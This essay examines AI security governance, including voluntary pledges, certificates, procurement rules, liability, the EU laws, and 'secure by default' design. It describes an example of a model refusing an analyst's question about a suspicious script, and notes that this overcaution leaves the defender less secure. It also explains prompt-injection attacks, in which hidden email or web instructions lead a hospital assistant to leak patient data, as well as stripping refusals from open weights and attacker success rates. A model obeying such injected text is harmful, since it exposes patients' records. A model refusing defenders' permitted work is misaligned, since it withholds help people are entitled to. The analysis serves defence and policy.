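Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to reviewers for the non-profit Future of Life Institute (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, July 2026). In the same review, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best grade for safety frameworks was a B-, and two of the nine companies got an F.

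On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a new accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four parts: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign this accord.

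The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. This is an improvement on 2023, because an outsider can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies' minimum standards are internal. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Much of it also concerns harm that models might do to other people's systems, rather than attacks on the models themselves.

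### Certificates

A certificate gives a company something to show a customer who can't inspect the product. Its value depends on what the assessor looked at.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI. A certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it handles AI. The organisation must assess its risks, decide what to do about them, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any of them if it can justify doing so. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, then returns each year to check that the routines continue, but does not have to test the product by attacking it.

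Suppose the hospital's supplier holds this certificate. Its risk register lists hidden instructions in emails, and its engineers suggest having a member of staff approve every outgoing message. The sales team objects that customers are paying for automatic replies. A senior manager rates the risk as moderate, accepts it, signs the entry and schedules a review for next year. The auditor finds a named risk, a recorded decision and a responsible manager, as the standard requires. The supplier then ships the assistant with automatic replies on, and a stranger uses hidden instructions in an email to get a patient's test results.

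The certificate was accurate and did some good. Someone at the supplier had to consider the risk and sign for it, and after the leak the supplier will have to show the auditor how it responded. But a hospital would have been wrong to take the certificate to mean that the assistant was secure.

A test of conformity with EN 304 223 would look more closely at the system itself. ETSI assigned this test to a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development when the standard was launched, according to Wired-Gov. The test for ETSI's older consumer device standard is a likely model. In that test, the supplier first states which provisions it claims to meet and how. A laboratory then checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision and whether the product matches the description. Each test ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result.

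If TS 104 216 works the same way, the hospital would state that its assistant logs every message it sends. The tester would have the assistant send a message and look for it in the log, which is a stronger check than reading a policy on logging. This method would be less useful for the vaguely worded requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, and the tester would have little field evidence for choosing which attacks to try. In the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

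### Purchasing conditions

A buyer can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale, and a supplier that refuses to meet it loses the contract. A single hospital has little power to impose such a condition, but the US government has a lot and has begun to use it.

The annual defence law that took effect on 18 December 2025 has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy must cover data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

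Section 1513 directs the department to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it buys. The framework will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) reports that the department must then add the framework to its contract rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, through which defence contractors prove that they protect sensitive information. Until the framework appears in contracts, Section 1513 binds the department but not its suppliers.

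Civilian agencies can already use a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a "deviation", which allows agencies to use it before the formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

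The clause is about safeguarding data in large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft applied to contractors that supply such models and to those that use them in federal work. An accounting firm that summarised government files with a chatbot would have had to comply. The draft also required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause. The final text includes some changes that industry groups had asked for.

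Contract terms have more force than public promises because a supplier that breaks them may have taken money dishonestly. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with contractors that accepted the government's cybersecurity terms but did not meet them.

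The hospital may benefit too, if its supplier finds it easier to build one secure product than to maintain two versions. But suppliers can also sell a hardened edition to the government and the ordinary one to everybody else. The hospital would then need to ask for the same terms as the government, and most private buyers don't even check their suppliers' security.

### Liability and insurance

Liability applies after harm occurs. A patient whose test results went to a stranger might sue the hospital, and the hospital might sue its supplier. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what reasonable companies do, so even a voluntary standard can count against a company that never adopted it.

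To win compensation, the patient has to discover the leak, trace it to the assistant and prove a loss, which many victims will never manage to do. The hospital has a contract, but software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes. If the cap is one year's fees of $250,000 and the breach costs the hospital $5 million, the supplier pays at most a twentieth of the loss.

The EU has made some liability claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a court can consider cybersecurity requirements when it decides whether a product was defective. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. A patient who took a wrong dose because someone had tampered with an AI assistant might therefore have a claim, but one whose test results were only leaked would probably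 have to rely on data protection law.

In the US, the law on harm caused by AI agents is unsettled. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies are facing lawsuits over loss of control. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Even if the bill passed, a court would have to decide who is at fault when a hospital gives a model tools and the model uses them to obey an attacker.

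Insurers can act earlier, because they choose whom to cover and at what price. They ask applicants which controls they use, and a company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication on all the relevant systems. The company agreed to give up the policy.

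AI is harder to insure than ordinary computer systems because so many customers depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of a $5 million breach. The expected cost is the same whether or not the breaches are connected:

200 × 0.02 × $5m = $20m a year

If the breaches are independent, the insurer can expect about four claims a year and set its premiums accordingly. But if all 200 hospitals use the same assistant and the only danger is one shared flaw, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once every 50 years. It may then cap its cover or exclude AI altogether, and if it excludes AI, it has no reason to ask how well the hospitals secure it.

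### Legal duties

A law applies whether or not customers ask the right questions or victims find a lawyer, but only to the companies its definitions cover. The EU's AI Act has two main articles on security, and they cover different companies.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to keep those systems at an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European committees have not finished yet.

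Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. A bank's program for scoring loan applicants is high-risk, but its customer service chatbot isn't. The utility's assistant may count if it is a safety component in the electricity supply. The hospital's assistant probably doesn't count, unless it sorts emergency patients by urgency or qualifies as a medical device that needs outside assessment. So Article 15 probably won't apply to an assistant that reads strangers' emails and can open patient records. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has a rule on default configurations, may cover some of its software.

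Article 55 binds developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. These developers must test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement is close to the 2023 promise on model weights, but it is legally binding. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

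A company that breaches Article 15 or Article 55 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For small companies that breach Article 15, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, and the European Commission enforces Article 55.

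The two articles also apply from different dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Article 15 generally won't apply to a private company's system that is on sale before the relevant date unless its maker significantly changes the design. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act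 Update* (2026).

The US has no comparable federal law, but California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and giving public bodies the power to verify them. New York and Illinois have similar laws.

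SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer can clearly break a commitment to "two-person approval for any copy of the weights," but can hardly break one to "appropriate access controls." Stelling and colleagues found plenty of similarly vague wording in existing frameworks, and they point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53.

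Three federal bills would go further. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. How much any of these bills would do for security depends on what regulators put in the standards.

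### Comparing the five

| | Who checks | What failure costs | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Researchers, journalists and sometimes an auditor the company hires | Embarrassment | Companies that promise nothing, or nothing specific |
| Certificate | A certification body that the company pays | The certificate, and perhaps some customers | Companies whose customers don't ask, and products outside the certificate's scope |
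| Purchasing condition | The buyer, or an assessor the buyer trusts | The contract, and possibly triple damages in US federal work | Companies that sell only to undemanding buyers |
| Liability and insurance | Courts after a breach, insurers before and after | Damages, higher premiums or loss of cover | Companies with capped contracts, or whose victims can't prove what happened |
| Legal duty | A regulator | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover in the EU, and up to $1 million per violation in California | Systems outside the law's definitions, and many already on sale |

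The hospital's supplier could escape all five. It may have promised nothing about email, hold a certificate for its management process, sell nothing to the government, cap its liability and fall outside Article 15. Such a supplier may be an ordinary company, and its security decisions would depend mainly on its own conscience and on what the hospital thought to put in the contract.

### Voluntary or binding

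Supporters of voluntary rules argue that nobody knows enough yet to write good binding ones. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Wang and colleagues are critical of voluntary commitments but accept that these let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. Companies may also record fewer weaknesses if each one they record could lead to a fine.

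Voluntary rules can also be quicker than laws. The six companies that signed the September accord gave themselves about three months to hire auditors. The EU passed a law in 2024 that included duties for high-risk systems, and the first of those duties will now apply at the end of 2027.

The speed of the accord is less impressive given how little it settles. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Companies can also withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, as four of the largest developers apparently did with their commitments to pause. Stelling and colleagues noticed that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow all the companies to lower their standards together. A voluntary scheme also does not bind the companies that stay out, which may well include the careless ones.

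The evidence dilemma is an argument against binding rules on anything that is too early to standardise, such as a pass mark for prompt injection. It is a much weaker argument against basic duties such as keeping logs and telling customers about known weaknesses, which would also produce much of the evidence that lawmakers lack. A government could make these duties binding now, have someone other than the company check compliance, and leave the choice of defences to voluntary guidance until there is better evidence about which ones work. To help the hospital, the law would have to define its scope by what an assistant can read and do, because a scope based on model size or a list of sensitive uses would probably not cover it.

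## What secure by default means

In 2023, Google called for AI models to be "secure-by-default" but did not define the term, and ETSI's standard does not specify default settings. But engineers have worked with the idea since the 1960s. Four texts, the latest a European law, together provide enough for a definition that an outsider could check against a product.

### From fail-safe defaults to European law

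In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling who can use information on a shared computer, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, nobody can open a file until they are given access to it.

Their main argument was that people tend to notice mistakes in a list of permissions quickly, but can miss mistakes in a list of exclusions for years. Suppose the hospital's database holds 40 kinds of record and its assistant needs three of them. The hospital could list the three that the assistant may open, or the sensitive ones that it may not. Next year the hospital starts to store genetic test results, and nobody updates the list. With a list of permissions, the assistant can't open the new records, and if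 it needs them, staff soon complain. With a list of exclusions, it can open them all, and probably nobody notices.

Microsoft adopted the principle as a rule for the software it sold. In October 2001 it began a programme to make its web server secure by default, and in January 2002 Bill Gates launched the company's Trustworthy Computing initiative in a memo to staff. In August 2002, *SD3 Forms Basis for Security Push* (Cherry, 2002) reported that the company's strategy was "secure by design, secure by default, and secure by deployment", and that its results were still inconsistent.

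The SQL Slammer worm soon showed why Microsoft needed all three. In January 2003 it attacked Microsoft's database software and made thousands of systems fail, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003). The worm exploited a flaw in the code, which was a failure of design. Many customers had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier, which was a failure of deployment. The defaults also contributed, because other products included a small version of the database that listened for network traffic, and owners often didn't know they had it.

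Microsoft engineers Lipner and Howard (2005) later explained the reasoning behind the second part in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. They told designers to assume that some flaws will remain in any product. Software should therefore run with as few privileges as possible, and features that most people don't need should be off by default, because an attacker can't easily use a flaw in a feature that isn't running.

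CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in April 2023, two months before Google's post, added the question of price by urging manufacturers to protect customers "out-of-the-box" at no extra charge. In October, CISA and agencies from twelve other countries published a fuller edition, which defines secure by default as resilience against common attacks without added cost or extra steps by the customer. It also asks manufacturers to make customers "acutely aware" that departing from a safe setting is a risk. The agencies say their principles apply to AI models, though some practices may need changing.

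The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 made security by default a legal duty. Manufacturers of software and connected devices must sell them with "a secure by default configuration", and customers must be able to reset a product to its original state. Security updates must be free. The Act does not describe a secure configuration, so each manufacturer must work one out from its own risk assessment. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to other terms for a tailor-made product.

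The rule on defaults does not apply until 11 December 2027, when the main duties take effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026). Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. A product already on the market by December 2027 is exempt from the rule on defaults unless its maker substantially modifies it. Once the rule applies, breaking it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

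It is less clear how much generative AI the Act will cover. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance distinguishes software that customers obtain and run themselves from software that runs remotely. An assistant that the hospital installs looks like a covered product, but a model it only reaches over the internet may not be, unless the model performs some of a covered product's functions.

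### A four-part test

None of the four texts contains everything a buyer would want, but together they suggest four conditions. A product is secure by default if:

1. it is protected as delivered, before the customer changes anything;
2. the protection costs nothing extra;
3. weakening it takes a deliberate act by someone who has been told the risk;
4. when something fails, the product refuses access.

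| | Protected as delivered | No extra charge | Weakening is deliberate and informed | Fails by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltzer and Schroeder | Yes: no access until someone grants it | Not discussed | Deliberate, but nothing on warnings | Yes |
| Lipner and Howard | Yes: few privileges, rarely used features off | Not in the definition | Guidance for users, but no required warning | Not in the definition |
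| CISA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the definition |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, but the manufacturer decides what is secure | Security updates only | Only partly: custom terms need explicit agreement | Not stated |

An outsider could check all four on the hospital's assistant in an afternoon. The first check is to install a fresh copy and see whether automatic replies are off. The second is to read the price list. If the supplier sells activity logs only with its premium plan, the assistant fails, because CISA expects manufacturers to include good logs in the basic product. A supplier that includes them will presumably recover the cost through the basic price, so customers who would never have bought logs will help pay for them. That is easier to justify where people other than the customers bear much of the loss from a breach.

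For the third condition, the tester turns on automatic replies to see what explanation appears. A box labelled "Enable smart replies" requires a deliberate act but doesn't explain the risk to the administrator. A screen explaining that a stranger's email could cause the assistant to send out patient data would meet the condition. For the fourth, the tester disconnects the service that checks permissions and asks the assistant for a record, which the assistant should be unable to retrieve.

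The fourth condition needs care in a hospital, where a doctor who can't open a record may make a dangerous mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder counted keeping out an authorised user as a violation of security. But the condition only requires refusing the assistant, so the doctor can still have another way in. The hospital can let doctors open records directly in an emergency and log each time they do. Similarly, a power utility can have its control software ignore a malfunctioning assistant while staff run the network by hand.

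The condition also exposes a weakness in a popular defence against prompt injection. A filter that scans incoming email for hidden instructions works by exclusion, because it lets through everything it doesn't recognise as an attack. If it misses one, the attack reaches the model and nobody is alerted. A rule that lets the assistant send messages only to approved addresses works by permission, so if an address is missing from the list, a legitimate reply fails to go out and someone notices the error.

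### Design, hardening guides and fixed settings

Secure by design, the wider idea, means that the manufacturer treated security as a requirement throughout design and development. CISA treats secure by default as one form of it, but in practice a product can still have one without the other. A supplier could write its software carefully and then ship it with every feature on, because features impress buyers. Another could ship careless code with nearly every feature off. The second product might do less harm at first, but customers would be exposed to its flaws when they turned features on.

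A hardening guide lists the changes customers should make to secure a product after buying it. Its length roughly measures how far the product is from being secure by default. CISA points out that many organisations don't know such guides exist, and that attackers can read them to learn which features are insecure. It recommends replacing them with "loosening guides", which start from a secure product and explain the risk of each change that would weaken it. The supplier that described how to switch off automatic replies on page 40 of its manual wrote a hardening guide. If the product came with automatic replies off, page 40 could explain how to switch them on and the risks of doing so, and a hospital that never read the manual would still have the safer setting.

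A default is a setting that can still be changed. CISA prefers a fixed setting where practical: "Ideally, a setting should not exist". Metere goes further in work on OpenClaw, a program that links AI assistants to chat services. Metere counts 78 modules in it that a regulated organisation would have to forbid, and argues that switching them off isn't enough because any upgrade or new installation could bring one back. Deleting them from the code makes the unsafe state "unreachable" and not just "unselected".

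That argument works well for a product built only for hospitals. It works less well for one shared by many kinds of customer, because a module that a hospital must forbid may be the reason a small business bought the program. Metere accepts that OpenClaw's own developers could not impose these limits without breaking their promises to users. A setting that nobody can weaken can also be insecure, as on a server with no login and no way to add one.

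### Whether defaults decide outcomes

The best figures come from Microsoft's cloud accounts. In October 2019 Microsoft began to switch on a set of protections called security defaults for new business customers, whatever plan they paid for. The protections include requiring multi-factor authentication and blocking older login methods that can't support it. Alex Weinert, then a security executive at the company, wrote in May 2022 that the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, which suffered 80 per cent fewer compromises than Microsoft's business customers as a whole.

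This is stronger evidence than the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials, because most of these organisations got the protection automatically by signing up after a certain date. But newer customers may differ from older ones in other ways, such as being smaller or having fewer old programs for attackers to exploit. Microsoft, which was promoting the feature, did not publish enough data to adjust for such differences. The true effect could well be less than 80 per cent, though it would be surprising if it were close to zero.

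Lipner and Howard report that Windows Server 2003 had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities than earlier versions. They compared products before and after Microsoft changed its whole development process, including training, code reviews and testing, so the improvement can't be credited to defaults alone. Some of the evidence that bad defaults do harm comes from professional testers. CISA and the National Security Agency listed default passwords and default configurations among the most common weaknesses their teams saw in large organisations. This shows that customers often leave defaults unchanged, but not how many breaches resulted.

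AI software has repeated the problem. Ollama is a free program that lets people run downloaded models on their own computers. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about ten months of internet scans had found some 175,000 Ollama servers, in 130 countries, that strangers could reach. Nearly half advertised that their model could call tools. Anyone who finds such a server can at least run up the owner's electricity bill, and may be able to do more if the tools reach anything valuable.

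The total overstates how many servers were open at any one time, because machines came and went over the ten months and a home computer whose internet address changes may appear more than once. Some of the servers could be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. A scan also can't show how many owners were harmed.

A standard Ollama installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so it arguably passes the first condition. But if the owner changes one setting to reach the model from another machine, or uses a packaged version that already has the change, Ollama accepts connections from the network without requiring a login. An owner who wanted to use the model from a laptop in the next room may have exposed it to the internet. The act was deliberate but probably not informed, so Ollama fails the third condition. If it had required a password for outside connections,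 most of these owners would presumably have set one.

Censys also counted more than 21,000 installations of OpenClaw visible on the internet at the end of January 2026, within weeks of the program becoming popular. Many of them still required an access token, so not every visible installation was open. An open one would be more dangerous than an open model server, since OpenClaw has the credentials for its owner's chat accounts. Metere warns that if an owner connects it to an electric door, a vehicle or a machine tool, a mistake in a chat could damage property or hurt someone.

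Neither count proves that defaults caused the exposure, because nobody ran the same scan on a similar program that required a login from the start. Together with Microsoft's figures, though, the counts make it very likely that a large share of customers will keep the default settings.

### Hard cases

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its default settings largely stop mattering. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, written a cautious system prompt and supplied an output filter, but anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the prompt and filter. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar difficulty with "putting strings on information", which means keeping some control over information after releasing it. They found that computer systems that tried to do this were rare and incomplete. Their example from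 outside computing was the "Top Secret" label on a military document, which works because the reader fears punishment. The licence on an open model also relies on penalties, but much weaker ones.

Open weights can fail the third condition even though retraining a model to remove its refusals is a deliberate act, because the person who weakens the model is often not the person who relies on it. Suppose a volunteer publishes a smaller, faster copy of a well-known model with the refusals removed, and the hospital downloads it because it runs on cheaper hardware. The hospital did not weaken the model and may have received no warning.

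It therefore makes little sense to call open weights secure by default on their own, though the term can still fit the package they come in. A developer can publish weights in a file format that can't run hidden code when someone loads it, and provide hashes so that the hospital can tell the original from a volunteer's copy. The program that serves the model can require a login. These measures help customers who want to be protected, but they don't stop a customer who wants to misuse the model.

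The popularity of web access is a poor guide to how dangerous it is in an AI assistant. Lipner and Howard would expose by default only the features that the vast majority of customers need. Most people who buy an assistant probably want it to search the web, so web access could be on by default under that test. But web pages may contain hidden instructions, and an attacker can also use web access to get data out, by tricking the model into requesting a web address that contains a patient's test results.

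The danger comes mostly from combining access to private records with access to the outside world. An assistant that can search the web but can't see private data has little to leak, and one that can read records but can't reach the outside world has no easy way to leak them. A supplier could reasonably deliver the assistant with web search on and have the software switch it off when the hospital connects the records database. An administrator who wanted both would have to read a warning before turning search back on. Checking each default separately would miss the risk of the combination, so a tester has to check what the product does when the customer connects the systems it was sold to work with.

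**A model that refuses security questions.** An analyst at the hospital finds a suspicious script on a server and asks the model what it does. The model declines because the script looks like malware. This leaves the hospital less secure, at least until the analyst finds another tool, even though the refusal may seem cautious.

All four conditions are meant to protect the customer, and the people whose data the customer holds, from attackers. Refusals of this kind mainly protect other people from the customer. They may be justified, since the next person to ask about the script could be a criminal who wants to improve it, but a supplier can't cite them as proof that its product is secure by default. The fourth condition doesn't require them either, because it covers refusing access when a check fails, not refusing to answer a question. If the supplier offers fuller answers to defenders who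 prove who they are, that is a deliberate and informed exception. Charging them more for it would be hard to reconcile with the second condition.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has an exception for tailor-made products, those made to one customer's order. The exception makes sense for a research laboratory that wants a model server without a login on a network with no internet connection. The law's operative text applies it to only two duties, secure defaults and free security updates. One of the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, seems to allow departures from the essential requirements more generally, but a recital can't override the operative text.

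A standard product with a few changes is not tailor-made, so a supplier that sells the same assistant to 300 hospitals can't escape the rule by putting each hospital's logo on it. If a hospital did commission its own assistant, its signature on a contract would show that it had acted deliberately, but whether it was informed would depend on what the supplier explained. Few people would later accept a sentence in an appendix waiving "standard configuration requirements" as enough explanation. The patients whose records are at stake don't sign anything, which is a reason to read the exception narrowly.

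### When customers switch strict defaults off

A common objection to strict defaults is that people turn them off. If the hospital's assistant can't send a reply without approval, a busy manager may remove the approval step in the first week. The supplier will then have annoyed its customer without making the assistant more secure.

Some customers will do this, but a strict default can survive a lot of it. Let h be the share of customers who would secure a loosely configured product by themselves, and s the share who would switch off the protection on a strict one. The loose product leaves 1 − h of its customers unprotected and the strict one leaves s, so the strict default does better whenever

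s < 1 − h

If 15 per cent of hospitals would harden the assistant themselves, the other 85 per cent would be left exposed. The strict version therefore leaves fewer hospitals exposed as long as fewer than 85 per cent switch the protection off. Microsoft's experience suggests that the share who do so can be far lower. Weinert wrote that most organisations left security defaults on, although their administrators could turn them off.

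The calculation may be wrong, because a customer who switches off a strict default could end up worse off than one who bought the product with loose defaults. A manager faced with ten restrictions may disable all of them when only one was causing trouble. Staff may give up on the official assistant and paste patient records into a chatbot on their own phones. An approval step can also stay on but give no protection, if a nurse who sees 200 requests a day approves them all without reading them.

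Saltzer and Schroeder's eighth principle, "psychological acceptability", is that a protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A supplier following this principle would ask for approval only when a message contains patient data or goes to a new address, and would let the manager relax that one rule for one clinic. CISA similarly asks manufacturers to weigh each new setting against the burden it puts on users, and to consult customers about how a change will affect their work. It also warns manufacturers against deferring to customers indefinitely, because it has seen some customers refuse to move to safer standards.

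A secure default is useful even when many customers switch it off, because the software can record that decision. If a supplier ships an assistant with approvals on and a hospital manager turns them off, the log can show who did it, when, and which warning appeared. If approvals had been off from the start, an auditor investigating a leak would have no such decision to examine.

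## Whether a model can be secure by default

A supplier that calls its assistant secure by default could be making the strong claim that the model itself resists attack as delivered, ignoring any instruction a stranger hides in an email. It could also be making the weaker claim that an attacker may sometimes fool the model, but the software around it limits the harm, for example by preventing a patient's test results from leaving the hospital. Google's call for models that are "secure-by-default" when organisations implement them fits both claims.

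To test the weak claim, an auditor can assume that an attacker controls the model, log in with the assistant's account, try to email a record to a stranger, and see whether the software stops it. The strong claim is much harder to test because it covers every email anyone could write, and the auditor can try only some of them. Current evidence indicates that the strong claim is false for the leading models researchers have tested. The weak claim can be true of a whole system if the owner accepts that the system will do somewhat less.

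### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

In 2023 Britain's NCSC warned that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The comparison also offered some hope, because programmers know how to stop SQL injection.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Suppose an attacker types a database command into the surname box on the hospital's website. The website's software sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and sends the contents of the box separately. The database treats those contents only as a surname, so it searches for a patient with that name and finds nobody, without having to check whether the text looks suspicious.

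A language model has no equivalent of the gap that a parameterised query leaves for data, because the hospital's instructions and the stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise the hospital's instructions, or by putting tags around the email to mark it as data. But the model has only learned to respect the tags, as imperfectly as it learned everything else, whereas the parameterised query works because of how the database is built.

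By December 2025 the NCSC had rejected its own comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because people with experience in web security may expect a similar fix, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also said that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

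The NCSC prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves, as the stranger tricks the hospital's assistant. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so organisations should concentrate on making attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

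This judgement applies to current models, and somebody may yet design one that takes instructions and data through separate channels. That would help, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because some emails are supposed to change what the assistant does. A hospital's assistant should cancel an appointment when the patient emails to ask, but ignore a request for somebody else's test results, and both requests arrive as data from outside.

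According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of leaks to bring about better defaults. Organisations are now adding generative AI to most of their software in much the same way, but it has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

### How often attacks succeed

Most defences that rely on a model to spot attacks have failed when researchers tested them against attackers who knew how they worked, as Nasr and colleagues found in *The attacker moves second* (2025). Anthropic cites that paper as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of known attacks, and its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports two kinds of test. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results.)

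The first is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and applied them to 37 scenarios. The second uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which practises on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the new one.

OpenAI runs its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October results for its successor. *FrontierBreach*, a November test by PromptArmor, which sells AI security, covers 22 models from several developers. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

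| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| | | 10 | 0.7% |
| | | 15 | 1.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| | | 15 | 4.8% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| Shade, no extra safeguards (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; at least one success in 31 of 40 scenarios |
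| Shade, with filters on incoming text | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 2.05% of attempts; at least one success in 18 of 40 scenarios |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks (TechRepublic) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks (Cross) | GPT-6 Sol | Rate per attempt | 2.87% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | Probably 5 runs per case, averaged | 2.4% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Same | 7.6% |
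| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Same | 10.0% |
| | Grok 4.5 | Same | 91.4% |

(PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". All its percentages fit a total of 210 runs per model, which would be 42 cases with five runs each.)

The choice of model matters, since attacks succeeded almost every time against the worst model in PromptArmor's test and about one time in forty against the best. In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks worked far less often than indirect ones, succeeding about 0.05 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01 per cent against GPT-6 Sol. This resistance to direct attacks helps the bank's chat window more than the hospital's assistant.

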